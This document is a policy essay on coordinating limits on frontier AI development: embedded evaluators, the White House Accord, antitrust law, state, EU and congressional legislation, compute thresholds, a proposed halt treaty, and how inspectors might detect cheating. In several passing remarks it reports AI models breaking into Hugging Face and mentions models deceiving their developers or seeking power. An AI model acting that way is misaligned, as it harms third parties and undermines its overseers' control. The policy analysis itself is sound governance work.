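Embedded evaluators are the most developed proposal for checking that developers keep to common limits. In Amodei's plan, they would verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. They could see whether a company had moved its effort to another kind of training or sabotaged a test score, which outsiders cannot tell from a released model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and plans to bring them in from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

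Evaluators who answer only to their host can't assure anyone else that the host is keeping to the agreed limits. Anthropic's rivals would need to know that its evaluators were free to report a breach to them or to a common body. The rivals would also have to host evaluators themselves. Karpf's objections matter more under an agreement, because a company that could be penalized has more to gain from influencing its evaluators.

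### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

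In a November post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman wrote that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals.

The accord is voluntary. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it morally binding and says legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is a little harsh, since outside auditors are a real addition, but the companies did not agree to hold back any capability.

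| Proposal | Limit | Condition for passing it | Checker | Consequence for breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-step plan (September) | A slower pace, with no figure | Outsiders confirm that models are aligned and safeguarded | Embedded evaluators | None without government action |
| White House Accord (29 September) | None on capability | None | Auditors the companies hire | None in law |
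| Common limits (22 November) | Perplexity and other measures, with no figure | Better ways to understand and monitor AI | Not named | Not named |
| Evolving limits (30 November) | Ability relative to people, with no figure | Proof of adequate safeguards | Not named | Not named |

The proposals partly complement one another. Combining Pachocki's condition with Amodei's evaluators and a numerical limit would give the companies three of the four parts. The fourth, a consequence for violations, is the hardest for companies to supply themselves. They could publicly condemn an offender or refuse to share research with it, but these penalties would be small compared with the benefit of leading the industry.

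### Competition law

Antitrust law also limits companies' freedom to agree to hold back their products. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to build better models could look like one. Safety isn't a reliable defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction.

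Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be doing so to protect the public, but a court would have to be able to tell their agreement from one that harms the public.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. Sharing safety research or common tests carries less legal risk than a joint cap. A limit that each company adopts by itself, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, also carries less risk. But a company that sets its own limit has no obligation to its rivals and can drop the limit at any time.

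Informal encouragement from the White House would not be enough to protect developers from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials gave no immunity. Private parties and state governments can also sue, so companies could still face lawsuits even if the federal government promised not to prosecute. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already provides a defence against antitrust lawsuits for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence, though nobody has shown that it would cover a limit on AI.

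### Developers outside the talks

Five of the ten or so developers within a year of the frontier have signed the White House Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, matters mainly as a chipmaker. Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have not signed. Most of these five non-signatories have released the weights of leading models, so if one of them exceeded a limit, everyone else might soon have the model too.

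Four of the five are Chinese, and there is little sign of an agreement that would include them. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal on 2 October, three days after the accord. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help contain an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds.

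Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This argument supports a moderate slowdown better than a long stop. The best followers are three to seven months behind, so a fixed limit among the five signatories would probably hold everyone back for at most that long, unless the followers slowed down once they had less to copy.

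An agreement among the five could still be useful. Much of the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI comes from each other, and a shared limit would remove that part. The five could also let the limit rise slowly instead of keeping it fixed. If followers depend on copying as heavily as Gan estimates, the five could slow down a great deal and stay ahead, but they would have to measure how fast the followers were advancing and raise the limit if they had underestimated them.

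## Laws and treaties that bind holdouts

A law can bind developers that refuse to sign a voluntary agreement. A government can fine a holdout, order it to withdraw a model or cut off its supply of chips, even if the holdout disagrees about the danger. However, governments can do this only to developers within their reach, and the American laws passed so far mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing, not to restrict their models.

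### How a law changes a holdout's choice

Suppose a developer could release a model 30 days early by skipping a legally required precaution, and the model would earn $50 million a day. Skipping the precaution would be worth $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, roughly Anthropic's revenue every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.4 billion for a company with revenue at that rate. Even a developer that expected to pay the European maximum would profit slightly from skipping the precaution. An order to keep the model off the market for 30 days would cancel the gain, so it could deter a holdout that treats fines as a cost of doing business.

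Laws also reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint for developers that favour it, because their rivals have to take the same precautions. This may be one reason some companies have changed their minds about regulation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked for a stronger version in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

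A government can reach a developer through its location, its customers or its suppliers. Six of the ten or so developers near the frontier are American companies, and American law can bind them because their offices and staff are in the country. None of these developers is European, but the EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in Europe. Neither approach works well against a foreign developer that gives its weights away and has few American or European customers. Controls on chips can still affect that developer, since it needs hardware wherever it works.

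### Laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. While it was still a bill, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) described it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and has stricter rules for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but it can't stop a release.

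The incident rules failed their first major test when the state did not consider the Hugging Face break-in serious enough for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act mostly covers incidents in which someone is killed or injured, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Wiener, who wrote the act, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed a broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

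New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, but New York won't be able to block a release either. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and all three states have focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

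The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation to the list. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But such an order applies only in Europe, so a developer could keep selling the model elsewhere, and a misaligned system in an American data centre would be just as dangerous to Europeans.

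California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations, which are not yet law, would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

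### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. When it was introduced in July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on how willing the regulator was to block a model.

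Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the other two proposals, the government has to act to stop a model. Hashim and colleagues observe that licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. One example is its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

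The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

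| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | What triggers it | Can it stop a deployment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (in force) | Developers of very large models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million | Training above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Training above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Any developer offering such a model in the EU | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Yes, in the EU |
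| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers | A finding that a model is dangerous | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | A planned release | Yes, until the regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | For the power to stop models, a serious and immediate danger | Yes, in an emergency |

The SAFE AI Act is the best suited of the three to addressing misaligned power-seeking, because it would put evaluators where developers build and test their models. A licence to release a model does not address harm that begins before release, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. The strongest models are also often unreleased. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2,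 its best public model.

The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At its recent pace, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 21 points in that time, slightly more than the 20-point rise that brought the leaders to the dangerous level in the earlier example.

### When the amount of training triggers the law

Legislators chose computation as a trigger because it is easy to check in advance. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but testers can't measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. Models trained with more computation have also generally been more capable.

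In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, and expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

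This weakens SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models had crossed the compute threshold, but the duties that apply to particular models would not cover those below it. A newcomer could also build a frontier system without ever falling under either law, which is a bigger problem for a rule meant to catch holdouts. However, McCandlish said "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the Mythos and Fable models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

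Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, 机器之心 reports. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and the problem will return.

The effect of a computing threshold also depends on which computation it counts. A training run can be small because the developer has already spent a lot of computing power on experiments and on generating training data with older models. The EU's rules count the computation used to generate such data, which makes them harder to avoid than a rule that counts only the training run.

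Legislators could use a low computation threshold only to decide which models need testing, and base any limits on the test results. A poorly chosen threshold would then mean some unnecessary tests or a few missed models. Legislators could also regulate any company that spends enough on AI research, whatever the size of its individual training runs. That would cover today's leading developers, but might miss a small developer that had copied their methods.

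### A treaty to halt development

Domestic laws can't bind a developer in a country that doesn't want to restrict it. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose an agreement enforced worldwide and led by the two countries, which would be the first members of its governing council.

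The agreement would initially cap training at 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as in the draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a comparable model under the cap without better methods. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

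Members would then find the world's AI chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would trace sales records, look for unusual power use, follow up whistleblowers' tips and inspect suspicious sites. They would also track new chips from the factory. As in the draft treaty, clusters outside monitored sites could have no more than 16 Nvidia H100s. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so these small clusters would pose little danger at first.

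Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would initially need constant physical access, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking. For permitted training runs, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

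The agreement also restricts research, because algorithms can improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

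Members would respond to holdouts and violations much as they would under the draft treaty, first with chip controls and sanctions and then, if those failed, by disrupting the project. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once alignment research has had several years of success and experts agree that the methods work, but they leave the exact conditions open. They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

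Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify these measures. People who think the risk is much lower, or that researchers could solve the problem in a year or two, would find it hard to justify giving up so many benefits.

### Why chips give a few countries so much leverage

A handful of countries could enforce limits on nearly everyone because few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chip designs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. American companies design the leading chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. If these countries agreed to withhold their products, most others could not build a large AI data centre for many years.

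China is the main exception. It makes its own AI chips, though they lag behind, and already has a large stock of foreign ones. Chip controls can therefore bind most potential holdouts without their consent, but probably not China, the most important one. This is a good reason to make China a founding member of the agreement instead of a target.

This leverage weakens as training requires less compute. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, after three years the 16-chip cluster could match the result of today's 10²⁴-operation run in under a month instead of two years. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable. The agreement depends on restricting research because chip controls alone would gradually stop working.

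McCandlish's disclosure suggests that there may be less time than negotiators assumed. backslashN argues that it is very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous. This is a serious problem for plans that let algorithms improve freely and monitor only the largest data centres. MIRI's proposed limit leaves more margin. If a frontier model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, algorithmic progress at the usual rate would take about three years to reduce that to 10²⁴, and the ban on research is meant to prevent that progress.

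### Deterrence, export controls and resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way for states to restrain one another without a treaty. A country that came close to a decisive lead in AI would threaten its rivals' security, so they would have good reason to sabotage its project. They could start with spying and cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

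The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on trust or on a holdout's signature. But rivals have to be able to detect a project and reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would then have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. If training came to need only a few hundred chips, spies might not find the project. Sabotage may also only delay a determined country, as it did when the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges.

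The MIRI researchers rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium in this scenario, compared with high under light regulation or an American national project. They rate the risk of war as high. These ratings are judgments, but they seem reasonable. Governments would have to agree, at least tacitly, on how much progress justifies an attack, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Deterrence is also aimed at a country that seeks dominance, so it would do less to stop a careless company whose work no foreign government regarded as a threat.

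Amodei would keep the export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it on AI safety. American officials can start without China's permission, and a longer lead gives American companies more time to be careful. But this approach gives China little reason to slow down. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could escape the trade restrictions by joining. Export controls would create a similar incentive only if Washington said what China could do to have them lifted. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which could eventually make such controls ineffective.

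A third alternative is resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan favour. Better-defended hospitals and power grids help against every holdout, including unidentified ones, and no foreign government has to agree to them. Resilience would also remain useful if falling costs made the other approaches fail. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will be much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. This is a strong objection to relying on resilience alone, but not to funding it alongside other measures.

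### Whether inspectors could catch cheats

The size of a secret project largely determines how easy it is to find. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in six months would take about 6,300 H100s, which use so much electricity that they would be hard to hide. Training one with 10²⁴ operations in the same time would take about 63, which would fit in one room. A violator could therefore slightly exceed MIRI's limit and probably not get caught, but it would gain little unless it had much better algorithms.

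Old chips are a bigger problem than new ones. Smugglers apparently moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That sum would buy about 96,000 H100s at $31,000 each, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. This is why Scher and colleagues want governments to search for existing chips as well as track new ones. The danger depends on how many chips are missing, so even a tiny share of the world's total can matter.

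Inspectors also need enough time. If they have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have a 72% chance of finding one that lasts a year, but only a 27% chance of finding one that lasts three months. Better algorithms help cheaters by making projects smaller and shorter.

Verification is more promising at known data centres. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log how it uses its chips and publish the totals after an audit. In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be enough to expose a company that ignored the slowdown, but not one that cheated a little. The method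 also would not reveal a data centre that inspectors didn't know about.

The agreement therefore couldn't rule out cheating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between trusting a treaty that a rival was secretly breaking and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. But imperfect inspections could still make cheating slower, smaller and riskier, and a project that has to stay hidden can't easily hire the best researchers or buy the latest chips.

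### Who would hold the power

Enforcing the treaty would give a few governments control over the world's AI chips and the authority to monitor researchers and decide which AI projects may go ahead. They could use this to spy on critics, protect favoured companies or punish other countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such abuse is possible but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they suggest shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and transparency.

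Their comparison is convincing if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is decades away, the treaty would concentrate power now to prevent a distant threat. The council's membership is also a problem because the United States and China would decide when to lift the restrictions, and both might enjoy being the only countries with a veto. Fixed renewal dates and seats for other countries would reduce this risk, but giving more members vetoes would make the treaty harder to change in an emergency.

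### Whether China would join

China has reasons to refuse. A freeze could lock in the American lead, as the Baruch Plan would have locked in the American lead in nuclear weapons, and inspectors could learn China's military and commercial secrets. But Scher and colleagues point out that under their proposed agreement the United States would give up its lead, and China would have an equal place on the council. China's government also has as much to lose as any other from an AI system that nobody controls. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt, but that this could change if their leaders came to understand the danger.

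The United States is not currently ready to sign a treaty, though the objection tends to assume it is. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so the United States is as much of an obstacle as China.

The two governments have made limited progress. In November 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The hotline for AI incidents followed a state visit in September 2026, and the White House statement that Amodei cites also encouraged further cooperation. Neither the agreement nor the hotline restricts what developers may build.

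Wider talks have produced no binding limit on capabilities either. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither has authority over developers. OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki have proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

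Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their whole agreement at once. Their plan begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control often has, and adds restrictions as political support grows. The hotline would fit into that first stage. Letting foreign inspectors into American and Chinese data centres would be harder, and the two governments would have to do it while AI training still needs so many chips that inspectors can find them.
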